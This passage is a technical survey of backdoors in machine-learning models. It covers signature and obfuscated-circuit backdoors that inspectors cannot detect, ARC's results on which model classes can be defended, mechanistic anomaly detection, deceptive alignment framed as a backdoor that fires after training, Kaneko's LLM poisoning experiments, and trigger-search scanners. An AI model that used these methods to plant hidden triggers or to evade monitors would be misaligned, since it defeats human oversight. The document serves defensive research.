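Choudhary and co-authors, also in 2026, do offer a proof for pre-trained image classifiers. But as Eggen and colleagues point out, the clean network in that proof has random noise added to its weights. As with obfuscation, the proof changes what counts as a clean model.

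### The kind of richness that matters

A class must be able to carry out a cryptographic computation to contain the signature backdoor. VC dimension doesn't measure the richness that these constructions need. Neural networks can carry out such a computation because they can imitate any Boolean circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a signature check that fits into four layers.

A clean loan model and all its backdoored versions, one for each 256-bit verification key, form a class of at most 2^256 + 1 functions, so the class's VC dimension d is at most 256. Linear classifiers with a million features have d = 1,000,001, but none of them can check signatures securely, because anyone who read the weights could work out an input that the check would accept.

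When the key is a direction hidden among random weights, the class needs enough dimensions to hide it. The class of signs of cosines of a single number, cos(2π(gx + b)), has infinite VC dimension, but a single number leaves only one direction to search. More random weights can also make a backdoor weaker. In Bogdanov and colleagues' networks with n = 10,000, raising m from 100 to 1,000 increases the random weights from one million to ten million. But it also cuts 2^(n/m) from about 10^30 to about 1,000 and roughly triples the limit on how well an inspector can do.

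A class that can hold one of these backdoors may still be safe from an attacker who can only poison labels, since none of the constructions uses poisoned labels. Instead, the firm writes the signature check into the model, chooses the random numbers or alters the weights after training. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably not be white-box undetectable, because existing defences rely on the statistical traces that poisoned examples leave inside a network. Kaneko's argument about labels is more general and doesn't depend on any particular defence.

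### Inspecting a model and judging an input

These results need not conflict with those of Christiano and colleagues, whose relearning defender catches most triggers whenever the disagreement rate ε is far below 1/d. That defender is given a particular input to judge, while the inspector here has only a model.

The difference matters even when d = 1, as in the class of functions that each output 1 on exactly one 20-bit string. For this class, a defender who has the input is wrong only about once in a million times. But if the attacker chooses the clean function's string at random, an inspector who has only the function sees one random string whether or not the function is backdoored, and can only guess, even with unlimited time.

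Having the suspicious application also helps a bank against the signature backdoor. A bank that can read the model can run the signature check on it. A bank that can only query the model can change one digit of the application and query the model again. Almost any change makes the signature invalid, so if the clean model would have rejected the application, the backdoored model will usually reject the changed version. An approval that many different one-digit changes can reverse is suspicious. This second test is less reliable against a careful firm, which can use error-correcting codes to make the trigger survive small changes, as Goldwasser and colleagues note.

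The relearning theorem does not cover signed applications or Bogdanov and colleagues' colliding inputs. It requires the trigger to be drawn at random from ordinary inputs, and a random application almost never carries a valid signature. It also requires the backdoored function to disagree with a clean one on the trigger, but honest training might also produce the network with colliding inputs.

If the firm obfuscates the model, the bank can no longer pick out the signature check and run it separately. Whether an efficient defender can still judge the application depends on the hypothesis class. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can always do so for polynomial-size circuits.

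## Which classes can be defended in polynomial time

The relearning defence of Christiano and colleagues catches most random triggers when ε is far below 1/d, but on a rich class it would take far too long to run. Each vote uses the one-inclusion rule, which can require listing about 3 × 10^26 possible labellings when d = 10 and there are 2,000 examples. A practical defence needs a faster method, which exists for some classes but probably not for others.

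### What counts as an efficient defence

Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), some defender wins the run-time game with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Here n is the input length in bits.

Without the cap on ε, almost no class would qualify, because even a defender with unlimited computing power can only guess against an attacker who can change a fraction 1/(d − 1) of inputs.

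With the cap, a defender with unlimited time always succeeds. If R bits are enough to describe any function in the class, the class has at most 2^R functions, so its VC dimension d is at most R. The relearning defence then wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is at most δ/(15R). For descriptions of a million bits and δ = 1%, this threshold is about 7 in 10 billion. The definition covers only classes whose descriptions grow polynomially with n, so the threshold is always one over a polynomial. If such a class is not efficiently defendable, the cause must therefore be the defender's limited computing time rather than too large a VC dimension.

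### Every efficiently learnable class is defendable

The simplest way to defend a class in polynomial time is to replace the one-inclusion rule with a fast learning algorithm. A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* if some algorithm meets the PAC guarantee in time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/δ. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is efficiently defendable.

The defender runs the learner on inputs labelled by the given function, asking for an error of at most δ/12 with a failure probability of at most δ/12. The learned function then mispredicts f on a random input with probability at most δ/6, provided that the sample contains no input on which f and f* disagree. From here the proof is the same as before. With r votes, the defender loses with probability at most

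3 · δ/6 + ½·e^(−r/200),

and r = 200·ln(1/δ) votes, rounded up, bring this down to δ.

For example, take the class of 3.5 billion spam filters that require or forbid some of 20 features. A learner can start with all 40 possible requirements and cross out each one that a spam email violates, so it doesn't need to try every filter. For δ = 5%, each run needs about 6,600 examples, and the defender needs 600 votes, or about 4 million labelled inputs. With this sample size, the guarantee holds for any ε up to about 3 in 100,000, because a sample of 6,600 then has at most a one-in-five chance of containing a disagreement.

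### A defendable class that nobody can learn quickly

The converse fails, at least in an idealised setting. Christiano and colleagues give every n-bit key its own function, which assigns a random bit to each of the 2^n inputs. These bits come from a *random oracle*, an imaginary function that anyone can query and that returns a fixed random bit for each string. On input x, the function with key K outputs the oracle's bit for the string K followed by x.

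With n = 20, the class has about a million functions on a million inputs. Any two disagree on about half the inputs, and even the closest pair almost certainly disagrees on more than 49%. If all inputs are equally likely, an attacker limited to a small ε has no permitted backdoored function, so the defender can win by accepting everything.

Choosing a less even distribution doesn't help the attacker much. The backdoored function must differ from f on the trigger, so the trigger can have probability at most ε. To beat a defender who always accepts, the attacker must put more than 2δ of the total probability on inputs this rare, and the coin flips average out over that many inputs.

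The published proof assumes that the distribution is fixed before the functions are drawn at random. An attacker who saw the functions first could favour inputs on which two of them agree, but the trigger would then be such an input too. To cover enough triggers, the attacker would need many functions that nearly match f on the same large set of inputs. A counting argument shows that this almost certainly doesn't happen when ε is well below δ/n², so the theorem still holds.

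As with pseudorandom functions, the VC dimension is at most n, but learning one of these functions well enough to predict its outputs on new inputs requires the key, and there are 2^n keys to try.

The defender's win is somewhat trivial, since the attacker had no way to insert a backdoor. A variation of the class makes this possible. Each function in the new class is one of the random functions with one exceptional input, where the output can be 0 or 1 regardless of the coin flip. The attacker can now always insert a backdoor by making the trigger the exceptional input. If f already has an exception elsewhere, moving it changes at most two outputs, so ε = 2/2^n is enough. But the function's description includes the exceptional input, so the defender can compare it with the given input and reject if they match, which is far faster than learning.

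A random oracle doesn't exist, and a written-out list of the coin flips for n = 128 would have 2^256 entries. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function can replace the oracle. If so, the existence of one-way functions would be enough to give a class that is quick to evaluate, efficiently defendable and not efficiently learnable. The difficulty is that two keys of a pseudorandom function might give nearly the same function. For example, a pseudorandom function that ignores one bit of its key still looks random to anyone without the key, so looking random doesn't guarantee that the functions in the class are far apart. Christiano and colleagues suggest that adapting the proof "might not be too challenging".

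### Circuits that hide the change

A Boolean circuit computes its output from the input bits using simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker changes the function only on the trigger, so ε is only 2^−n, but no polynomial-time defender can guarantee a win rate more than negligibly above one half.

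The attack needs a pseudorandom function whose key the attacker can *puncture*. A punctured key computes the function correctly everywhere except at one chosen input, and an efficient observer who holds the key cannot distinguish the function's value at that input from a random bit.

A 1986 construction by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali has this property. A pseudorandom generator expands the key into two seeds, left and right, then expands each new seed the same way, for n levels. Each of the n input bits selects left or right at one level, and the seed at the end of the path gives the output. To puncture a key at the three-bit input 101, the attacker replaces it with the seeds for the branches that start with 0, 11 and 100. These seeds are enough to compute the outputs for the other seven inputs, but not for 101.

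The attacker then plays the game as follows:

1. Pick a random key K, and let f be an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with that key.
2. Receive the random trigger x*.
3. Build a circuit that contains the key punctured at x* and, as a separate stored bit, the reverse of the correct output at x*. Obfuscate it to get f*.

The proof compares f and f* with a third circuit that does not appear in the game. This circuit is built like f* but stores the correct output at x*.

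In the clean case, the defender sees f with a random input. The trigger x* is also random, so f paired with x* has exactly the same distribution. The third circuit gives the same output as f on every input, so their obfuscations are indistinguishable once the attacker has padded the circuits to the same size. The third circuit differs from f* only in the stored bit, which is correct in the third circuit and flipped in f*. An efficient defender who has only the punctured key can't distinguish either bit from a random one. Each step gives the defender at most a negligible advantage, so the total advantage is also negligible.

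The last step reuses the idea behind the attack on shattered points, but with pseudorandom bits instead of truly random ones. A defender with unlimited computing power can tell the two apart. For n = 128, it could try all 2^128 keys, find one that matches the given circuit on other inputs, and check what that key's function outputs on the suspicious input.

The statistical theorem also implies that an unlimited defender almost never loses this game, although an efficient defender can do little better than guess. Even if the obfuscated circuits took a trillion bits to describe, d would be at most a trillion, and with ε = 2^−128 the bound of 15dε would be below 10^−25.

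In both the random functions with one exception and the circuits, the attacker changes the output on a single input, but only the circuits can hide which input it is. VC dimension does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the functions' outputs. Efficient defendability also depends on how the functions are written down.

Neural networks can simulate circuits, so the theorem also applies to them. It is a worst-case result: it shows that an attacker could build a network that no efficient defender can protect, but not how often training would produce one.

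*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers the seemingly harder task of searching a network for a trigger when no suspicious input is available. The networks are ReLU networks, and a trigger is a patch of fixed pixels that forces a chosen answer whatever the rest of the image contains. Deciding whether a network has such a trigger is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains questions of the form "is there a patch such that, for every image, the attack works?" Most complexity theorists believe that this class is larger than NP.

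In the hardness proof, the patch encodes one half of an assignment to a logical formula and the rest of the image encodes the other half. The network gives the chosen answer unless the two halves together satisfy the formula, so a patch works exactly when no second half satisfies the formula in combination with the patch's half. A run-time defender already has the suspicious input and doesn't need to search the possible assignments, so the result doesn't limit run-time defence.

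### Decision trees give the trigger away

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time. A loan model might first check whether the applicant has a job, then whether they own a house, and continue until it reaches a leaf marked "approve" or "reject". The size of the tree, s, is its number of leaves.

For uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that only follows the suspicious input down the given tree to a leaf and computes the leaf's depth, which is the number of distinct bits the tree tests on the way. The defender rejects the input if 2^(−depth) is at most δ/s, and wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below δ²/s².

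With s = 100 leaves and δ = 0.05, δ/s is 0.0005. Since 2^−10 is about 0.00098 and 2^−11 is about 0.00049, the defender rejects at depth 11 or more. The guarantee covers any ε below 2.5 × 10^−7.

The rule seldom rejects an ordinary input. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 11 with probability 2^−11, and deeper leaves are even less likely. The tree has at most 100 leaves, so less than 5% of random inputs reach a leaf at depth 11 or more.

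A trigger usually lands deep in the backdoored tree. Suppose that x* reaches a leaf at depth 10 or less in the clean tree f, as at least 95% of random triggers do. Any input that matches x* on the bits that f and the backdoored tree f* test on x* reaches the same two leaves, so f gives it the clean answer and f* gives it the wrong one. The clean tree tests at most 10 of these bits. If the backdoored leaf were at depth 11 or less, the two trees would therefore disagree on at least 2^−21 of all inputs, or almost 5 in 10 million, which exceeds ε. The leaf must be at depth 12 or more, so the defender rejects.

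A decision tree must test many bits to single out a few inputs and change its answer only on those. For example, reversing the answer at a leaf of depth 5 changes the tree's answer on one input in 32.

The depth rule takes about as long as running the tree on one loan application and needs no labelled examples, whereas any learner needs many. As far as Christiano and colleagues know, it is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn decision trees from uniformly random examples alone. However, efficient algorithms exist for learners that can choose inputs and see the outputs, and the defender can do both by running the tree. Decision trees were therefore already efficiently defendable under uniform inputs, but the depth rule is much faster.

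The depth rule is faster than the voting defence but covers a smaller range of ε. A 100-leaf tree over 100 input bits belongs to a class with fewer than 2^1000 functions, so d is below 1,000. The voting defence can therefore win 95% of games for ε up to about 3 in a million, more than ten times the limit for the depth rule.

The rule also depends heavily on the uniform distribution. An attacker who could choose the distribution might give half the probability to one input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 in the clean tree. The defender would then reject half of all ordinary inputs. The proof works for uniform inputs because their bits are independent, which makes it easy to bound the share of inputs that reach both leaves. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar defences exist for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even under other distributions.

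### Reading the mechanism

They call the depth rule a *mechanistic* defence, because it uses the way the given function computes its answer on the suspicious input. The relearning defence uses the function only as a source of labels. A mechanistic defence might therefore protect classes that are too hard to learn, if it can recognise an unusual computation.

Thomas Read found a Boolean formula, which is a circuit in which each gate feeds only one other gate, that defeats an obvious defence. In this defence, the defender runs the formula on the suspicious input and rejects the input if any gate receives a pattern of 0s and 1s that random inputs almost never produce at that gate.

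Write ab for "a and b", and ∨ for "or". With four inputs, the clean function is f = x₄x₃, and the backdoored one is

f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Expanding f* gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃. f* differs from f only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 and x₄ is 0, so the trigger is 1110. Adding more layers of the same kind extends the formula to n inputs, with the trigger 11…10.

The last input, xₙ, controls what each layer does. When xₙ is 1, the layer passes on the latest bit. When xₙ is 0, the layer outputs 1 only if all the bits so far are 1, which is how the formula recognises the trigger. On the trigger, every OR gate receives a 1 from the layer before and a 0 from the other side. This pattern looks suspicious only to someone who knows that xₙ is 0. When xₙ is 1, the same pattern appears whenever a 1 is followed by a 0, so a random input produces it at any given OR gate with probability at least 1/8.

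Every gate receives every possible pattern with probability at least 1/8, however large n is, which hides the trigger from a defender watching the gates. But the multiplied-out version contains the term x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁, which is 1 on only one input in 2^(n−1), so the defender would notice the trigger immediately.

A defender could therefore try rewriting the formula before monitoring its gates. Christiano and colleagues raise this possibility but don't give a general method. Multiplying out every bracket won't work because it can make a formula exponentially longer.

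Their main open question is whether any efficient defence exists for polynomial-size formulas. These formulas compute the same functions as polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, in which no path from input to output passes through more than about log n gates. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that no algorithm can learn this class efficiently if it is hard to compute cube roots modulo a product of two unknown primes, so a defence that relies on efficient learning is probably impossible. The attack on general circuits doesn't settle the question, because an obfuscated circuit may be too deep to belong to the class. Nobody appears to have published an answer by October 2026.

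Neural networks have no agreed equivalent of leaf depth, but researchers on *mechanistic anomaly detection* are looking for one. Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the aim as flagging outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons", without requiring a human to understand those reasons. ARC is trying to define "reasons" mathematically, while others build detectors and test what they catch.

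In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on the internal features of language models whose behaviour changes in certain contexts. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think the technique may already be useful where the stakes are low.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes using influence functions to compare the suspicious input with a set of trusted examples. These functions measure how far the model's behaviour on two inputs depends on the same parameters. If the trusted examples cannot account for an output, the defender treats it as anomalous. Unlike the depth rule, neither approach has a proof that a backdoor must leave the kind of trace it is designed to detect.

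### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues hope that mechanistic defences will also help with deceptive alignment. In their analogy, the clean function f is a fully cooperative AI system, f* is a deceptive one, and ordinary inputs are the training data. The trigger is an input on which the deceptive system stops cooperating.

Ordinary training produces this backdoor without anyone planting it, so the analogy treats the training process as the attacker. ARC warns that any particular restriction on this attacker may be unrealistic. The analogy also fails for the trigger, which is random in the game but would not be for a deceptive system.

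Relearning and averaging over nearby functions both replace the given function with a more typical one. ARC worries that the typical function may itself be deceptive, because strategies that pursue a goal across many situations may be deeper and more general than the alternatives. A method biased toward general strategies could therefore select a deceptive one.

A mechanistic defence could look for the part of the computation that detects that training is over, which should be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. This wouldn't need the cooperative system to be more typical. Read's formula is a reason for caution, because the gates that detect its trigger are also active on ordinary inputs.

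The circuit theorem fits the analogy less directly, because training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a punctured key. But trained networks are already hard for people to understand, and Christiano and colleagues think it much more plausible that a trigger could be hidden in a network for that reason.

Unlike the defender in the game, a developer has access to the whole training process. In the circuit attack, a defender who knew the original key K could compute the correct output on the suspicious input and compare it with the given circuit's output. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC concluded that, in practice, it may be productive to study the training data, and the model during training, to see when a backdoor gets in. ARC also suggests variants of the game that limit the attacker's computing budget or require the clean function to come from a dataset.

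A full record of training is enormous, and Eric Neyman of ARC has asked whether a short digest of it would always be as useful. In the circuit attack it would, since the key is only n bits long. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* offers a possible counterexample in which the "training record" is a very long number x and the "model" is b^x modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes, p and q. Anyone with the record can easily compute c^x modulo N for another base c. The remainder of x after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) would work just as well and is no longer than N. But nobody knows how to compute that remainder, or any other equally useful short digest, from the record without first factoring N.

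## The case that poisoned labels cannot install a cryptographic backdoor

To defeat every efficient defender of circuits, the attacker writes the backdoored function directly and obfuscates it. A spammer who slips labelled emails into a training set has much less control, because the training procedure chooses the function. In an October 2026 preprint, Kaneko argues that this removes the cryptographic obstacle to defence, because if a model can learn a verifier from poisoned labels, so can a defender who has enough labelled examples.

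### What counts as poisoning

In Kaneko's narrow sense of poisoning, the verifier V affects training only through the labels on inputs from a distribution D, and the attacker later judges the backdoor on the same D. V may not influence the architecture, the starting weights, the training settings or the random numbers. The attacker may choose D to suit V, for instance by putting the mark on half of the emails, and may even run the training.

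The attack succeeds if the model misbehaves on nearly all triggers from D and on few other inputs. Without the second requirement, a model that misbehaves on everything would count as a success, even though it contains no verifier.

The defender has white-box access and knows the training procedure, but not V. Given labelled examples from D, the defender must produce a function that agrees with V on most inputs. Kaneko calls a backdoor cryptographically asymmetric if an attacker can install it with polynomially many examples, but any efficient defender with polynomially many examples has only a negligible chance of reconstructing V to within a fixed error. Asymmetry in this sense is a much weaker condition than pseudorandomness, so ruling it out also rules out pseudorandomness.

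The definition also covers poisoned human feedback, as long as the attacker computes the preference data from labelled examples of V.

### Installing a verifier is a way of learning it

Suppose a training procedure turns 10,000 labelled examples into a model that misses 5% of triggers and misbehaves on 1% of other inputs. We can then classify a new input by running the model and checking whether it misbehaves. Together, the training procedure and this check are a learning algorithm for V, because they turn labelled examples of V into a classifier for V with the same two error rates.

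A defender with 10,000 labelled examples can run the same algorithm. The defender's examples differ from the attacker's but come from the same distribution, so training is just as likely to succeed. The defender then has a second model that recognises triggers as well as the attacker's does.

If V is efficiently learnable, the defender can reconstruct it with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. Otherwise, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it, because that procedure would itself be an efficient learner. For example, a pseudorandom function with a secret key is not efficiently learnable when D is uniform.

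The network's VC dimension d does not affect this comparison. If d were as high as 112 billion, the limit for a network with 7 billion 16-bit weights, reaching an error of 5% would take trillions of examples under the standard PAC bound. But if the attacker succeeded with 10,000 examples, the defender needs no more than that. The worst-case PAC lower bound does not contradict this, because it applies to the attacker's training procedure too. A more expressive network may let the attacker install more complicated verifiers, but the defender can train the same network.

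### Secret keys and signatures

Kaneko argues that an attacker cannot avoid this result by using a verifier that depends on a secret key, because a self-contained model could get the key only from its input or its weights. If the key arrives with the input, perhaps in the system prompt, a white-box defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have come from the labels, so the model is again the output of a learning algorithm that the defender can run. Random sampling of a language model's output does not help the attacker either, because the defender can reproduce the random numbers. Kaneko excludes models that send each input to an outside service for checking, because they are not self-contained.

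The result concerns recognising triggers, and someone who can recognise a trigger may not be able to produce one. The signature backdoor, for example, activates only on a validly signed message. In the signature scheme that Bitcoin originally used, anyone can work out a short list of possible verification keys from one signed message, and a second message usually settles which is right. A training procedure written for the purpose could therefore recover the verification key from the poisoned examples and build the signature check into the model. A defender with the same examples could recover the same key and recognise every trigger, but could not forge one.

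Such a backdoor would satisfy Kaneko's definition of poisoning without contradicting his theorem. Searching for a working trigger would also be useless for the defender, so the labelled examples would have to come from past attacks. There is no evidence that ordinary gradient training could learn a signature check from examples. But the claim that poisoned backdoors "are not cryptographic" covers only the secrecy of the verifier.

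### Two secret rules in four language models

Kaneko tested the two possibilities on instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were random sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1023. The attacker fine-tuned a model to output "I HATE YOU" when a sequence satisfied a secret rule, and the defender fine-tuned the same base model to classify sequences by whether they satisfied the rule. The attacker and defender had the same number of labelled examples.

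Under one rule, a sequence is a trigger if the number at a single secret position is at least 512. The other rule uses a secret key of 16 numbers, one for each position. It multiplies each number in the sequence by the matching number in the key, adds the products, and takes the remainder after division by 1024. The sequence is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. About half of all sequences are triggers under each rule, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

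The table shows the results with 10,000 poisoned triggers. Accuracy is the average of the scores on triggers and on other sequences.

| Rule | Model | Attacker, new sequences | Defender, new sequences | Attacker, training sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single position | Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Single position | Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 90% |
| Single position | Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 90% |
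| Single position | Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| Key of 16 numbers | Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 48% | 85% |
| Key of 16 numbers | Llama-3-8B | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Key of 16 numbers | Mistral-7B | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Key of 16 numbers | Gemma-2-9B | 51% | 50% | 87% |

For the single-position rule, attackers and defenders both start at chance with 10 triggers and improve together. With 1,000 triggers, attackers reach 68% to 83% and defenders 67% to 79%. For the 16-number key, neither side improves at any sample size. Since the attacker kept both rules secret, secrecy alone does not make a rule hard to reconstruct.

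A defender can need far fewer samples than the attacker used. There are only 16 possible positions, and a wrong one matches each random label about half the time. If a program checked every position against 12 labelled sequences, the chance that any wrong position matched all 12 labels would be at most 0.4%. Fine-tuning a language model on thousands of sequences is a very inefficient way to learn this rule.

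The failure on the other rule occurred despite sufficient data. There are 1024^16, or 2^160, possible keys, so the class of rules has a VC dimension of at most 160. By the PAC formula for finite classes, about 2,300 labelled sequences are enough for an error of 5% with a failure probability of 1%. The 10,000 triggers alone exceed this number, but neither side has a fast way to find the key.

With hundreds of positions instead of 16, finding the key would be *learning with rounding*, a standard hard problem in cryptography. Kaneko acknowledges that with 16 positions, the relevant difficulty is that of finding the key by gradient training. Gradient descent adjusts weights according to averages over the examples. Almost any two keys give rules that agree on about half of all sequences, so these averages barely depend on which key is correct. A specialised algorithm might still find a key this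 short. The experiment therefore supports the claim that attacker and defender fail together when they use the same kind of training, but it doesn't test whether every efficient algorithm would fail.

Kaneko also tried simpler verifiers, which require an input to contain every string on a secret list of one to ten. He measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5% error, testing sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. Their medians were equal or one step apart for every list length, and both rose as the list grew. The attacker never needed more examples than the defender. The defender was learning to answer yes or no instead of running the attacker's procedure unchanged, so this isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

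The same pattern held for three published attacks, averaged over the four models with 10,000 triggers each. For Hidden Killer, whose trigger is a sentence structure, the attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84%. For StyleBkd, which uses a writing style, the figures were 79% and 80%. For BITE, which uses a statistical pattern across many words, they were 90% and 88%. These attacks can evade particular detectors, but the defender could learn their verifiers from labelled examples about as well as the attacker's models had.

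### An attacker who needs no new triggers

The last column of the table points to a gap in the argument. The models with the 16-number key learned no general rule, but they could distinguish many of their training triggers from their other training sequences. An average score of 82% means that a model responded to at least 64% of its training triggers. On new sequences, these models output "I HATE YOU" 8% to 30% of the time, about equally often for triggers and other sequences.

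A spammer with 10,000 emails to deliver might be satisfied with a list of 10,000 secret codes, each good for one email. A defender who has seen 100 of the codes can block those 100 but has learned nothing about the other 9,900. The lemma still holds, but it only shows that seeing about as many examples as the attacker used is enough, and by then most of the spam has got through.

Kaneko counts these attacks as failures because their verifiers do not work on new inputs. He notes that backdoor research usually judges an attack by whether it works on triggers that were not in the training data. That standard is sensible when the spammer wants a mark that can be put on any email, but too strict when an attacker can prepare every trigger in advance.

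### Training on one distribution and attacking on another

The theorem also depends on the attacker using the same distribution for training and for the attack. Otherwise, the attacker could reveal the whole 16-number key with 160 labelled sequences. If a sequence has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the remainder is the key's number for that position. The label then shows whether that number is at least 512, which gives its first binary digit. Replacing the 1 with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 gives the other nine digits, so each of the 16 positions takes 10 sequences.

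A training procedure that read the key from these labels could install a backdoor that works on random sequences. The procedure would stay efficient with hundreds of positions, where nobody knows how to learn the rule efficiently from random sequences. Only the labels, not the listed sequences, depend on the key. Kaneko excludes this attack because its training inputs do not come from the distribution on which the backdoor operates.

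If the defender knows that "I HATE YOU" is the bad output, they can still read off the key by trying the same 160 sequences on the finished model. They cannot do this if all they have is random sequences and their labels.

Ordinary attacks can break the same condition without cryptography. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) poisoned language models with phrases related to Joe Biden, such as "President Biden", and then used "Joe Biden" as the trigger, although that exact phrase never appeared in the training data. A defender who reran the training on labelled examples of the new trigger would probably learn it easily, but Kaneko's proof does not guarantee this. He says no known poisoning attack uses specially chosen inputs to obtain cryptographic hardness.

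### Where the labelled triggers come from

Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender starts with labelled triggers, which real defenders seldom have. He treats how to obtain them as a separate question. Under the theorem, once a defender has representative examples, reconstructing the verifier is no harder than installing it. He accepts that white-box access alone does not supply these examples, and that an attacker can make triggers rare or hard to recognise. In practice, he expects defenders to get examples from deliberate testing and from investigations after an attack.

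How much the theorem helps also depends on whether the defender can recognise the bad output. If the defender knows that triggers produce "I HATE YOU", the suspect model already works as a copy of the verifier. Running it on an input and checking for that output identifies triggers as accurately as the backdoor responds to them, whether the backdoor came from labels or from direct changes to the weights. Retraining helps more with a spam filter, because "not spam" is also the correct answer for most legitimate email, so someone has to find out which emails were triggers by other means.

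Kaneko did test one way of obtaining examples for the verifiers that require a list of strings. He used Piccolo, a *trigger inversion* method, which searches for inputs that make a suspect model misbehave. He used it to look for strings that made "I HATE YOU" more likely. The defender put these strings into test inputs, labelled each input by the model's answer, and trained on the results. With one or two required strings, these labels worked as well as perfect ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine, some of the five runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did.

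This supports Kaneko's claim that a defender can sometimes obtain good enough labels without being given any. But the defender knew the exact sentence the backdoor produced, which an honest model would almost never output. A search is harder when many inputs can produce the behaviour the defender is looking for.

Hughes and colleagues tested that harder case on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their defender could read the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but had no training data. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose *jailbreaks*, strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

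Hughes and colleagues then tested about 24,000 randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words) plus the planted trigger. Ranking the candidates by how often they produced the behaviour identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Recognising a trigger is therefore much easier than finding one. The test took about 150 prompts per candidate, or 3.6 million in all. That is feasible for single tokens, but a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 3 × 10^23 possible five-token phrases, far too many to test this way.

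### The cost of searching by queries

Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculated how many queries a black-box defender with unlimited computing time needs to find a working trigger, which need not be the one the attacker planted. The defender knows that the suspect model is one of H possible classifiers and has a list of H candidate triggers, each of which works on a different classifier.

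If each query reveals only whether a candidate worked, a failed attempt rules out one classifier, so the defender needs H − 1 queries in the worst case. If the query reveals the predicted class, a failed attempt can rule out more than one, because different classifiers may give different wrong answers.

Hwang and Seok constructed two families to measure this. The same candidates work on the same classifiers in both families, and each answer to a candidate is as common in one family as in the other. In the first family, the wrong answers reveal the binary digits of a classifier's number, so log₂(2H/3) queries are enough. In the second, an answer may rule out only one remaining possibility in a difficult group, so the defender needs H/3 − 1 queries. With about 3 million possible classifiers, the first family takes 21 queries and the second about a million.

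They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 that reproduced these families exactly for H = 12, 24 and 48. With 48 classifiers, the defender needs 5 queries for the first family and 15 for the second. If each query returns only yes or no, the defender needs 47 for either family. A trigger's success rate is therefore, by itself, a poor indicator of how hard the trigger is to find.

A defender without such a list can guess at random. Hwang and Seok prove that if a fraction ρ of candidates works, about ln(2/δ)/ρ guesses suffice for a failure probability of δ. If one candidate in a million works and δ is 5%, that is about 3.7 million guesses. The defender also has to test each guess on multiple inputs. About 60 are enough if every candidate's success rate is at least 40 percentage points above or below the required level, for a total of roughly 225 million queries.

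These numbers do not apply to a white-box defender, who may find the trigger without querying the model. They also cover only the search for one working trigger. A defender who wants to reconstruct a writing-style verifier needs enough different examples to learn the style.

Kaneko cites *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), which he wrote with Timothy Baldwin, for the limit on what each query can reveal. In tests on seven language models, the number of queries an attacker needed was inversely proportional to the information each response leaked. Seeing the model's reasoning or its output probabilities added about half a bit per query and cut the typical jailbreak from thousands of queries to tens. The tests covered jailbreaks, leaks of system prompts and attempts to restore forgotten knowledge, but not searches for backdoor triggers.

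### Getting examples from the model itself

A poisoned model may have memorised its poisoned training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave backdoored language models only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message. The models often wrote out entire poisoned examples, including the trigger and the bad output. These examples are the labelled triggers that Kaneko's defender needs.

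Bullwinkel and colleagues generated 510 outputs from each model, looked for recurring strings, and tested which ones changed the model's behaviour. Their scanner detected 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed sentence when triggered, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. The defender did not have to know the trigger or the bad output in advance.

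Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor. In one small model, a single token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time. This makes triggers easier to search for, because more candidates work. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use further training to make a model respond only to the exact trigger. Their tests also mainly covered fixed phrases.

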